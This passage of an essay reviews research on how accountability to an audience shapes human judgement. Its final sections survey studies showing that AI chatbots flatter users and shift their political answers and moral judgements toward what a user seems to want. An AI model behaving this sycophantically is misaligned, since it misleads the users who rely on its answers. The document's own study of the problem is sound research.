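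Defensive bolstering of a first opinion doesn't explain the results well. Everyone had already formed a private judgement, so bolstering should have made accountable researchers and account managers cling to theirs, but they gave more weight to the data they saw afterwards. A better rival explanation is that people under pressure use the method they know best. Creatives may trust their instincts after years of using them, whatever their colleagues think. Asking some creatives to justify their predictions to the head of research would help test this. If they then relied more on the data, the audience would be the more likely cause.

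But accountable staff also relied more on their own judgement when the research was uninformative, which suggests that they had examined it closely and weren't just performing for their departments. They were also more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. This is a problem for a manager whose departments already disagree and who uses confidence to decide whom to believe.

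### Before and after an election

Candidates mostly have to win over voters, but once elected president they also have to deal with Congress, the courts and foreign governments. A 1981 study by Tetlock compared American presidents' statements before and after they took office, covering campaigns from William McKinley's to Gerald Ford's. According to Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically. That's OK. For Now*, every president except Herbert Hoover used more complex rhetoric after winning.

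Learning how complicated the job is doesn't easily explain this shift. Tetlock told Beck that he looked for it almost immediately after presidents took power, before they'd had much chance to learn. Presidents who ran for re-election also began to speak more simply again, according to Scientific American, and they can hardly have forgotten what four years in office had taught them. This is good evidence that campaigning itself lowers the complexity of what politicians say.

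Speeches are weaker evidence about what politicians think. The volunteers in 1989 wrote confidential notes, but a president's speeches are for the public, and a speechwriter may have drafted them. A candidate who understands the trade-offs may leave them out because voters like certainty. Campaign speeches and statements from office also have different purposes, which makes their scores hard to compare. And a president has to balance goals that a candidate can promise one at a time, so, as with the British Columbia forestry officials, a change in scores could come from the new job rather than the new audiences.

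Audiences other than voters may also reward simplicity. Accountable Governance describes an analysis of hundreds of performance reports, in which those with simpler words, more emotion and a more authoritative tone tended to receive more favourable formal responses. Agencies that have performed well probably find it easier to write simply and confidently, so the style may not have caused the favourable responses. But if it did, even an official who reasons carefully about conflicting demands would do better to leave some of that reasoning out of the report.

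### Disorder or thoroughness?

Researchers in public administration disagree about whether answering to several audiences is good for an organisation, but most have emphasised the harm. Schillemans and colleagues found that 36 of 47 recent studies explicitly discussed multiple or conflicting accountability, mostly as a problem.

*Pathologies of Accountability* (Koppell, 2005) gave the problem its best-known name, "multiple accountabilities disorder". Koppell argues that people mean at least five things by accountability: transparency (being open about what one did), liability (facing the consequences), controllability (doing what one's superiors want), responsibility (following the rules) and responsiveness (meeting people's needs). An organisation can do well on one and badly on another, for example by following every rule without meeting anyone's needs. An organisation that tries to satisfy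 all five may fail at each of them.

Koppell illustrates this with ICANN, the organisation that runs the internet's system of addresses, which attracted a lot of criticism in its first four years. Koppell attributes some of its leaders' difficulties to conflicting expectations. But ICANN was also new and doing an unfamiliar job, and such organisations can expect criticism even from audiences that agree with each other.

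Others think that conflict between audiences is partly the reason for having several. Van de Sande's *Beyond Arm's Length* (2023) sets out Colin Scott's argument that overlapping forms of accountability act as a backup, because one audience may catch a mistake that another misses. Information that an agency produces for one audience can also help the others. Because audiences care about different things, a decision that has to withstand scrutiny from all of them is less likely to ignore something important. For example, a court may look for unfair procedures, while patients notice that the nearest hospital has closed.

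Both sides could be right, but about different amounts of pressure. Suedfeld and colleagues report that planning in simulation experiments becomes less integrated when time is short or people have too much or too little information. An agency might therefore notice a trade-off it had missed when it gains a second audience, but with ten audiences its staff might be too busy responding to them to think about the trade-off.

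The National Health Care Institute in the Netherlands is a useful case because both the benefits and the drawbacks are visible. The Institute is a regulator, partly independent of the health ministry, that must promote good, affordable and accessible care. In 2015, eleven organisations representing patients, insurers, hospitals and health professionals began negotiating a national standard for emergency care under its supervision. Van de Sande and colleagues studied the process through documents, interviews and about 50 hours of observation.

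One proposed rule required the doctor in charge of an emergency department to have two years of relevant experience. The rule was meant to protect patients at night and at weekends, when inexperienced doctors often run small departments. Small hospitals expected trouble finding doctors with that experience. In 2018 their association told the press that stricter rules might put hospitals out of business, and that ministers could explain to citizens why they had to travel further. Parliament then asked the government to consider the effect on the regions, and the minister wrote to the Institute about access to care.

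At the ministry's request, the Institute also had another regulator estimate the rule's cost, which came to only about €1.1 million. But 52 hospitals, 60 per cent of the total, didn't yet meet the rule around the clock. In April 2019 the negotiators reduced the requirement to one year.

A critic could call this the watered-down compromise that Koppell's argument predicts. A defender could reply that the small hospitals had drawn attention to a real danger, and that a rule most hospitals can't follow doesn't protect anyone. To choose between these views, we'd need to know whether patients did worse under less experienced doctors than they would have done with a longer journey to hospital. Van de Sande's study can't tell us, because it looked at how the Institute made its decisions.

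The argument continued after the reduction. The medical specialists wanted to judge doctors by the tasks they could perform instead of by years of experience, and the other organisations thought the idea had come too late and needed more work. In May 2019 the Institute used its legal power to override the negotiators and asked its expert board, the Quality Council, to settle this rule and another about expertise in treating elderly patients. The council heard from 15 organisations that August.

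*Incorporating public values through multiple accountability* (2022), the journal version of the case study, concludes that the Institute's many audiences made the process less efficient but helped it deal with conflicting values. Two rules were still unsettled after more than four years of negotiation, but the effect on small hospitals and their regions received much more attention after their association went to the press. This depended on the association's ability to get into the newspapers, and a group with an equally good argument but no press office might have had no effect.

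Those involved also repeatedly passed the matter on. The hospitals challenged the ministers, the minister wrote to the Institute, and the Institute turned to its council, which went back to the organisations that had failed to agree. This looks like buck-passing, and the Dutch government had given the overriding power to a semi-independent agency to keep some political distance. But some of the steps were useful. A conference in June 2019, for instance, concluded that national standards should leave room for regional differences.

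The researchers had unusually good access to all this, but they weren't entirely outsiders. The Institute partly funded their work, under an agreement protecting their scientific independence, and van de Sande helped to organise the conference. The dates establish the delay, but the judgement that the consultation was worth it relies more on participants' views.

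## Does answering to others improve judgement?

It's hard to tell whether years of consultation gave Dutch emergency departments better rules, because nobody knows what the right rules were. Experimenters can choose tasks in which mistakes are easier to recognise. For example, the order in which people read the evidence shouldn't change their verdict, and someone who is 90 per cent sure of each prediction should be right about nine times in ten.

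On several tasks like these in the 1980s, accountable people did better. On others they did worse, even though they were thinking harder.

### Fewer familiar mistakes

People often give too much weight to whatever they learn first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. A criminal case that opens with the incriminating evidence can seem stronger than the same case presented in reverse order. In a 1983 study of judgements about a murder trial, Tetlock found that accountability eliminated this effect and improved people's memory of the evidence, but only when they knew they were accountable before they saw it.

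Accountable people were also less quick to explain behaviour by character, as when they judged whether an essay showed its writer's real views.

The personality experiment by Tetlock and Kim is the most convincing of the three because the experimenters could check people's predictions against the answers the test-takers had already given on their questionnaires. Accountable people predicted more accurately and were more realistic about how accurate they were, and the greater complexity of their thinking statistically accounted for both improvements. The murder case experiment showed only that the order of the evidence no longer swayed accountable people, who could still have reached the wrong verdict.

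Schillemans looked for similar benefits among professionals in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), an experiment inspired by one of the classic studies. The 248 participants were regulators and students, who had to reach a judgement from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' decision time and their recall of the information, and they showed no recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one learns last. These are improvements in how the regulators worked. On accuracy, Schillemans highlights that regulators did significantly better than students, so experience may do more than accountability to make regulators' judgements accurate.

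Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to a replication, but it isn't a direct one because both the participants and the setting were new. It supports the general idea that accountable people take in evidence more carefully. It doesn't show whether repeating the original procedures would produce the same results.

Accountability can also harm judgement in many ways. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which it made people put more resources into failing projects or accept reasoning that sounded plausible but was wrong. Hall and colleagues add increased age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations. Some of these harms are easy to blame on laziness or self-protection, but people who show the dilution effect are trying to be thorough.

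### When irrelevant facts weaken a good prediction

The dilution effect is the tendency to make less extreme predictions after learning irrelevant details. For example, most people who know only that a student called Robert studies 31 hours a week will predict good grades. People predict grades closer to the average if they also learn that Robert is cheerful, that his friends consider him honest, that he plays tennis a few times a month and that he has never dated anyone for longer than two months.

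The usual explanation is that people judge by resemblance. A student who does nothing but study is a close match for the popular image of someone with top grades. A cheerful tennis player who studies just as much is a weaker match.

Tetlock and Boettger suspected that accountability would make this worse, and tested this in 1989 with 160 students. The students predicted the average grade of Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some learned only his study hours. Others also received irrelevant facts, facts that supported the same conclusion, or facts that pointed the other way, such as that he found most courses boring despite studying 31 hours a week. The experimenters told everyone that the average grade was about 3.0 and that they could predict this if they found the information useless. Half the students expected a taped interview afterwards about the kinds of information people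 use to form impressions, while the other half were anonymous even to the experimenter.

This table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0, in either direction:

| What students knew about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and contradictory facts | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |

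The irrelevant facts reduced the prediction by a little under half among unaccountable students and by more than four-fifths among accountable students. Accountable students' predictions moved closer to the average after they read irrelevant facts about tennis than unaccountable students' predictions did after they read relevant evidence that pointed the other way.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose Robert's study hours on their own suggest a grade 0.6 above average, and four irrelevant facts each suggest an average grade. Someone who gives the study hours half the weight will predict 0.3 above average. A more conscientious person who gives all five facts equal weight will predict 0.12 above average. These predictions are close to the real results, although nobody knows whether the students combined the facts this way.

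What the accountable students wrote suggests that they were working hard to find a use for every fact about Robert. One took his short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that cheerful people are superficial. A third thought that playing sport showed energy, which would help his grades. Before the experiment, at least 80 per cent of a separate group of students had rated each of these facts as useless for predicting grades.

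Accountable people made predictions at least as extreme as everyone else's when they knew only the study hours, and more extreme ones when the extra facts supported the same conclusion. This suggests they weren't just playing safe by staying near the middle of the scale. They became cautious only when they had a reason to, or had convinced themselves that they did.

The complexity scores are consistent with this. Among students who received irrelevant facts, accountable ones averaged 2.10 and unaccountable ones 1.50, and students with higher scores made more moderate predictions (a correlation of −.46). However, complexity explains only part of the effect. The correlation between being accountable and making an extreme prediction was −.36, and after adjusting for complexity it was still −.21, though no longer statistically significant.

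The students also judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, and the pattern was the same. On an 11-point scale, irrelevant facts moved accountable students' judgements from 2.55 points away from the middle to 0.45, and the other students' from 2.35 to 1.45. This is reassuring, but the same students seem to have judged both cases, so the two results aren't independent, and each version of the experiment had only ten students. Aleksovska et al. (2019) list two 1997 studies, by Glover and by Hoffman and Patton, of how accountable auditors handle irrelevant information. These studies can help show how widely the effect applies, but they don't test whether the student experiment would replicate.

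### Was it really a mistake?

Nobody had Robert's actual grades, so this experiment can't show that accountable students were less accurate. If study hours are a poor guide to grades, a prediction of 3.1 might be more accurate than one of 3.6, even if the person made it for bad reasons. But the students were inconsistent, because information with no predictive value changed their predictions. In laboratory tasks with a definite right answer, such as guessing which bag a set of marbles came from, Tetlock and Boettger consider dilution clearly an error.

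They also defend the students. People don't usually mention irrelevant things in conversation, so if an experimenter tells you about Robert's tennis, it's reasonable to assume that it matters. An accountable student has even more reason to assume this, because the experimenter is about to ask which information she used. The promise of an interview may itself have given her the impression that she should use more of it.

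If this defence is right, dilution should mostly disappear when people learn that a computer picked the facts at random, because then nobody meant anything by including them. Tetlock and Boettger also expected it to disappear if the facts were so irrelevant that no amount of effort could connect them to Robert, such as news of methane storms on Jupiter.

Even if the students behaved reasonably, the practical problem remains, because real files are full of details that nobody selected for relevance. A manager who has to justify a hiring decision may treat every line of a CV as relevant.

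### The option that is easiest to defend

Accountability can also distort choices when people have and understand all the relevant facts. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson found that people who have to justify their choice of product favour middle options. Suppose a shop sells a basic camera for $100 and a better one for $200, and an office manager would choose the basic one. The shop then adds a professional model for $400. The manager doesn't want it, but it makes the $200 camera a compromise. She buys the $200 camera because she can now tell her boss that she avoided both the cheapest and the most expensive option.

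If part of what the manager wants is an easy conversation with her boss, adding the third camera changes something she cares about, even though the first two cameras are the same as before. Under standard theories of rational choice, adding an option you don't want shouldn't change which of the others you prefer. Tetlock (2000), in *Cognitive Biases and Organizational Correctives*, says that it may often be sensible to pick the most easily justified option when a choice is complex or unfamiliar, even if this breaks the rules of consistency.

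I think the defence helps the manager more than her company. The company wants the camera that suits its needs, but it is now paying $100 more for one that is easier for her to justify.

### When does accountability help?

Lerner and Tetlock concluded in their 1999 review that only a fairly specific kind of accountability encourages people to think hard and criticise their own reasoning. People need to learn that they're accountable before they form an opinion, and they shouldn't know the audience's views. The audience should want accuracy, be interested in how people reach a judgement whatever the result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

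Each of these conditions rules out an easier way to satisfy the audience. Suppose a manager has to justify which of five applicants she hired. If she learns this only after choosing, she can look for reasons why she was right. If she knows whom her boss prefers, she can hire that person. If her audience mainly wants a confident or entertaining presentation, she can give one, and if it knows nothing about the job, it will accept any reason that sounds good.

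The audience's interest in the process matters because a good choice can turn out badly. Someone who answers only for results may worry so much about this that she thinks less clearly or hires the applicant nobody could blame her for choosing. The audience's legitimacy matters because she may otherwise resent the question and stick to her position.

Many workplaces fail several of these tests. Employees usually have a good idea of what the boss wants, and often have to explain themselves only after something has gone wrong. Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability don't improve thinking, but that it helps to answer to a respected audience whose views are unknown, without pressure to defend earlier statements.

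Under these conditions people will make an effort, but they won't necessarily be right. The dilution experiment met most of the conditions. The students knew about the interview before they read anything, had no earlier position to defend, and didn't know what the interviewers thought of Robert. They thought in more complex ways, as we would expect from the review, but their predictions got worse by the usual standard.

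So we also need to know about the task. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, ask separately when accountability reduces a bias, when it has no effect and when it makes the bias worse. We can imagine a case of each. Someone who skimmed the second half of a file will do better if having to justify her answer makes her reread it. Someone who never learned how to combine probabilities won't work out the method just because she has to justify her answer. And someone who already had the one useful fact may give it less weight after considering ten irrelevant ones.

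### Judging the process or the result

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions favour process accountability, which many researchers also recommend. Tetlock and Mellers collected the arguments for and against it when they considered how US intelligence agencies should evaluate their analysts.

People can manipulate results. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers got bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. Analysts could similarly improve their accuracy by making more easy predictions. Results can also be misleading without any cheating. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the disaster, the analyst who gave it will look wrong.

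But people can manipulate a process too. Analysts may spend their time convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous instead of trying to understand the world. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that outcome accountability protects dissenters, because an analyst whose colleagues call her methods sloppy can still turn out to be right.

A forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA was an unusually good test of holding people accountable for their accuracy versus their process. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people could give probabilities for 137 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. After everyone had taken the same 90-minute forecasting course, the researchers randomly assigned each person to be accountable for accuracy, for process, or for both equally.

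Half of the process score rewarded behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often and including links in written explanations. For the other half, trained forecasters rated how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the training.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 75 per cent chance scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it occurs. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

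When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33 (lower is better). The outcome group's lead over the process group grew over the ten months. The gap between these two groups was much less clear for individual forecasters. It was only just significant on the Brier score and not significant on a simpler measure of error, although the outcome group did better on questions that appeared later in the season.

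This is a problem for the advice to judge only the process, though I wouldn't conclude that the advice is wrong in general. The outcome group received accuracy scores whenever their questions were resolved, about three times a month. The process group learned the outcomes but didn't get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore come from better feedback, which an organisation could give people without making them answer for results.

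The process group also knew a lot about what their audience wanted because, unlike most laboratory volunteers, they had taken a course in the approved guidelines and received examples of good explanations. The study therefore tested a fairly well-designed set of official standards, the kind most organisations would use, rather than Lerner and Tetlock's ideal audience.

Forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate in all three groups, which makes the process group's result puzzling. Rewarding the signs of good forecasting may have made them less informative. A person who is curious about North Korea will update her forecast often and link to many articles, but someone else can do both to improve a score without learning much about the country.

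Process accountability did have one clear benefit, which was that its explanations helped other forecasters more often. Forecasters who read an explanation from the process group changed their own forecast 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. About 85 per cent of all these changes were improvements, and how much a change helped did not differ reliably between the groups. A thousand readings therefore led to roughly 90 improved forecasts for the process group's explanations and 70 for the outcome group's. An organisation that needs its staff to learn from each other might accept slightly worse individual forecasts in exchange.

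The tournament also had a group with no accountability, which scored 0.41, far worse than the others. I put less weight on this figure than on the rest because the researchers recruited these people separately and gave them neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, since training made no significant difference among outcome-accountable forecasters. But the lack of feedback could easily explain it, and the people themselves may have differed from the other forecasters.

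Few jobs provide more than a hundred questions with clear answers in less than a year. An official who approves one large dam may retire before anyone knows whether it was a good idea. Judging her by results would mostly reflect luck, or whichever result came first.

### Sensible for whom?

Avoiding a decision can be reasonable if the blame for it would be unfair. Suppose a new policy has a 90 per cent chance of benefiting the public by 10 and a 10 per cent chance of harming it by 20, for an average benefit of 7. The official who approves it will get a little credit if it works, worth 1 to her, and will lose her job if it fails, a loss of 20. On average she loses 1.1 by approving it. She can understand the policy correctly and still reject it, so to get a different decision, her employer would have to change what happens to her when a good bet fails.

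Tetlock argues that vagueness and buck-passing are often adaptive for people who must please several constituencies. I find this convincing as an explanation, but it only shows that evasion is good for the person who does it, not for the public, which still goes without the policy.

Caution can also look like better judgement when it only changes which mistakes people make. Tetlock and Mellers describe analysts who must decide, from sometimes ambiguous evidence, whether countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. If an agency punishes analysts for missed weapons programmes but not for false alarms, they will raise the alarm on weaker evidence. They will miss fewer programmes and accuse more innocent countries, without getting better at telling which countries have programmes. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is, and it may be reasonable to think that one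 is far worse.

Caution is harder to judge when the losses fall on identifiable people, as in Tetlock and Boettger's drug-approval experiment. Many people believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. On that view, refusing to approve a drug that kills some patients but saves more isn't an error.

However, this view doesn't easily explain why accountability made people more reluctant. If they thought it wrong to approve the drug, they should have thought so in private as well. Having to justify themselves may have made them take the moral question more seriously, but then we'd expect them to reject the drug openly and give that reason. Instead, accountable people were especially likely to delay or pass the decision on. I'd guess that people were cautious partly out of moral conviction, but evaded the decision more out of fear of blame.

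### Wisdom or weakness?

People who watch someone cope with accountability also disagree about what good judgement looks like. In the 2000 study, Tetlock gave questionnaires to about 650 middle managers in six American organisations, including an insurance company and government agencies, and 259 responded. In one scenario, senior management asks a manager called K.M. which projects to fast-track, and K.M. can't guess which ones they favour. In one version, K.M. sets out the pros and cons of every project and the trade-offs between them. In the other, K.M. picks the most promising projects and makes the strongest possible case for them.

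Tetlock labels these responses preemptive self-criticism and defensive bolstering, although K.M. hasn't publicly taken a position beforehand as the volunteers in the bolstering experiments had. The managers rated K.M. on traits such as open-mindedness and decisiveness, with higher scores meaning a more favourable view:

| Managers who rated K.M. | Balanced report | One-sided report |
|---|---|---|
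| Least conservative third | 5.39 | 4.05 |
| Most conservative third | 4.21 | 5.47 |
| Third with least need for closure | 5.54 | 4.04 |
| Third with most need for closure | 4.22 | 5.54 |

Need for closure is a preference for simple explanations and quick, definite answers. It correlated only weakly with conservatism (r = .21), and each predicted the ratings separately. Conservatism here means traditional conservatism, with its respect for hierarchy and its doubts about how far people can be trusted. A strong belief in free markets made no difference to how managers rated K.M.'s reports.

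The preferences almost exactly reverse. Many of these managers saw dithering in what Tetlock's earlier work treats as the best response to an unknown audience. In follow-up interviews with 26 of them, a popular saying among the sceptics was "Real managers make decisions, they don't talk about them". Managers on the other side thought you were in trouble once you stopped hearing a little voice telling you that you might be wrong.

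Most of the people Tetlock contacted didn't take part, and those who did were rating a few sentences about a stranger. They might judge a real colleague by whether that person's projects succeeded. Still, an employee who reasons carefully about every side takes a risk if she doesn't know who will read her report.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence could reduce it. If simple rules of thumb work as well as long deliberation for some kinds of decision, people who admire deliberation should be willing to do less of it in those cases. The dilution experiment gives them some reason to do less, while the experiments on first impressions and overconfidence give the sceptics a reason to do more. Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether it's worse to blame an employee for bad luck or to excuse a lazy one. Tetlock doubts that evidence will change many minds about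 those.

People's views about process and outcome accountability also depend on what they want a policy to achieve. Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013) found in two studies of working managers that conservatives generally preferred outcome accountability and liberals preferred process accountability. The split widened when the subject was the efficiency of public schools and reversed when it was affirmative action. If the managers' preferences came from a general theory about which system produces better judgement, they shouldn't have reversed with the subject.

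## Do AI models tell a known audience what it wants to hear?

People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift their views toward the audience's, unless they have already taken a stand. AI chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is using them. The chatbots don't have to face anybody afterwards, so they aren't accountable in the way Tetlock's volunteers were. But developers usually train them on people's approval, which could have a similar effect.

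### Training on approval

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how developers turn it into an assistant. They first train it on example questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. The remaining steps are called preference training. Raters, who may be people or other AI models, compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which can score new answers. The assistant then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

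If raters are slightly too likely to choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model will learn to give such answers higher scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how training on those scores changes a model's answers. In the standard model of raters' choices, the odds that a rater prefers one answer to another are e^(difference in scores). Ideal training then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

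Suppose a user states a false belief. In this made-up example, the assistant originally agrees 20 per cent of the time, and raters prefer agreement to a correction 60 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. If β is 1, agreement rises to 27 per cent. If β is 5, it rises to 65 per cent, so the assistant agrees more often than raters preferred agreement. If raters had instead preferred the correction 60 per cent of the time, a β of 5 would have cut agreement to 3 per cent.

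The result depends heavily on how often the assistant agreed with the false belief before training. An assistant that originally agreed once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1 per cent of the time after the harder training. The example also assumes that all agreeing answers get the same score. In reality, a few with extremely high scores could increase agreement even if corrections scored better on average. When Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on real models, they found that reward models often favoured agreement and that this predicted which way training moved the assistant. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score.

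Developers also limit how far preference training can change the assistant, and they now do much of their training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. So we can't assume that raters are the cause every time a current model agrees with a user.

### How the problem became known

Researchers call a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear sycophancy. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that models often gave the answer a user seemed to prefer, and that larger models did so more. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found the same behaviour in several AI assistants and traced part of it to the preference data. Shapira and colleagues point out that most of this evidence was observational, and often couldn't separate the effect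 of a biased reward model from that of the algorithm that used it.

The public heard about sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. In an example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert says preference data can encourage such answers by giving supportiveness too much weight relative to accuracy.

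### Telling a model who is asking

An experimenter can compare models with people who have a known audience by keeping the question the same and changing what the prompt says about the user. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this with 450 American political dilemmas in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. Each dilemma came with a short news item containing evidence for both sides, and the model had to give an opinion. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others included a first-person statement arguing for one side, and some included both. Three AI judges scored the answers from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

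The group label alone moved all 13 models toward the views they could expect from that group. The gap between the rightward and leftward shifts was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5, 14.4 for GLM-4.7 and only 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When users stated an opinion, the order of the models was almost reversed. Llama had a gap of 10.3 points, while Kimi had a gap of −5.2 because it moved away from the user's opinion. Across all 13, the models that responded most to a label tended to respond least to an opinion (a rank correlation of −.76). The other ten models tested were o4-mini, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Granite 4.1 8B, MiMo-V2-Flash, Nova Lite and Phi-4.

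A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have made Kimi look independent. When a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-wing position, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right, toward the views expected of the user's group rather than the one she had stated. The exact size of this shift is uncertain because the judges agreed with each other less when a prompt contained both a label and an opinion.

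In another exception, six models moved less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the most right-wing group, than for Committed Conservatives. In the answers Fu and colleagues inspected, these models seemed to write about the group from the outside.

The label is closer than the stated opinion to what Tetlock's volunteers knew about their partners in 1989. But Fu and colleagues told the model in their prompt that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". A human analyst might reasonably take that as a request to tailor the analysis, so some of the shift may come from the model following instructions.

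In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put a short biography of the user before ordinary election-survey questions. The questions covered ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and the biographies varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. They left two of their ten models out of this part because the models gave too few usable answers or cost too much to run. The other eight all shifted their answers toward the user's stated ideology, which had far more effect than any other characteristic.

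Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives on a five-point scale ranged from 0.83 for Command A to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large fell in between. The two closed models, which were more recent, had smaller gaps of 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

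In 1989, students who listed their thoughts first ended up 1.12 points apart on a seven-point scale, depending on whether they expected a liberal or a conservative audience. That gap is 19 per cent of the scale's range. The equivalent gap is 17 per cent for GPT-6 Luna, 15 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5, and between 21 and 37 per cent for the open-weight models. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that the better models conform about as much as the students did.

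Unlike the volunteers, though, models may not need to think first. Fu and colleagues set their models to do as little reasoning as possible before answering, and the answers still shifted. "Heuristic" may therefore describe what models do better than what people do. An experimenter could test this by letting the same models reason for longer and seeing whether the shift grows.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that a user's vocabulary alone can change a model's answers. Asking about "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants", and making similar changes on other topics, moved the answers of all ten models, by 0.74 points on average. This test could also include Falcon 3 10B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The changes in wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of cases for the open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the closed ones, although GPT-6 Luna,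 a closed model, reversed on 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice questions. But the paired phrases don't mean quite the same thing, so a model could be responding to the claim in the wording rather than to the kind of person who would use it.

### Agreement in one direction

The 1989 volunteers moved further toward a liberal partner than toward a conservative one. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found a stronger version of this asymmetry in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and reports similar observations for xAI's Grok 4.3. The users in this study revealed their politics through the assumptions in their questions, as most people do, rather than by stating them.

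The table shows GPT-5.4 mini's average position, from −2 to +2, when users asked for information using realistic prompts written by another AI model:

| Topic (−2 to +2) | Neutral user | User on the − side | User on the + side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration (expand to restrict) | −0.02 | −0.78 | −0.04 |
| Russia–Ukraine (pro-Russia to pro-Ukraine) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| AI adoption (positive to sceptical) | about 0 | −1.00 | 0.56 |
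| Climate change (urgent to less urgent) | −0.39 | −0.78 | −0.02 |

On immigration, the model moved toward the views of users who wanted more of it but not those of users who wanted less. It also moved toward the views of Ukraine's supporters but not those of Russia's. Chalkidis concludes that the model accommodates users only in the direction it already leans, except on AI adoption.

Climate change fits this conclusion less well. The model never took the less urgent side, but it moved 0.37 points toward users who did and 0.39 points toward users on the other side. Whether this counts as agreement in one direction depends on whether we measure from the middle of the scale or from the model's usual answer. The usual answer seems the better baseline, because sycophancy is about how much the user changes what the model says.

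One-directional agreement isn't universal either. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, conservative biographies moved all eight models to the right. An explicit label may have a stronger effect than a hint, or the models themselves may differ. Nobody has tested these explanations by giving GPT-5.4 mini both kinds of prompt.

### Judging the person who is asking

Users also reveal what they would like to hear when they describe their own behaviour. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They showed each post to seven models twice, once as a stranger's story and once as a message from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticised the stranger in 94 per cent of cases, but in 27.7 per cent of those cases it did not criticise the user. The figure for Llama 3.3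 70B was 46.3 per cent, and GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B fell in between. The models rarely did the reverse, criticising the user but excusing the stranger.

This is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the first version asked the model to comment on the narrator's actions, while the second contained only the post. The models may have criticized less in the second partly because nobody asked them to. In a comparison without this problem, Li and colleagues added only that the user had been feeling lonely, and the models withheld criticism more often, by 12.9 percentage points on average.

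Personal details about a user can make a model more or less agreeable, depending on the situation. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models a made-up profile of the user's age, job and personality. They tested DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. An AI judge then compared answers written with and without the profile, so 50 per cent means the profile made no difference. In debates, the answer with the profile was more open to the user's view 70.4 per cent of the time. When users asked for personal advice, it was more accepting of how they framed the problem only 26.8 per cent of the time, apparently because the profile gave the models more to question. The profile made the models warmer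 in both situations, so a user might not notice the difference.

### Obedience, persuasion and sycophancy

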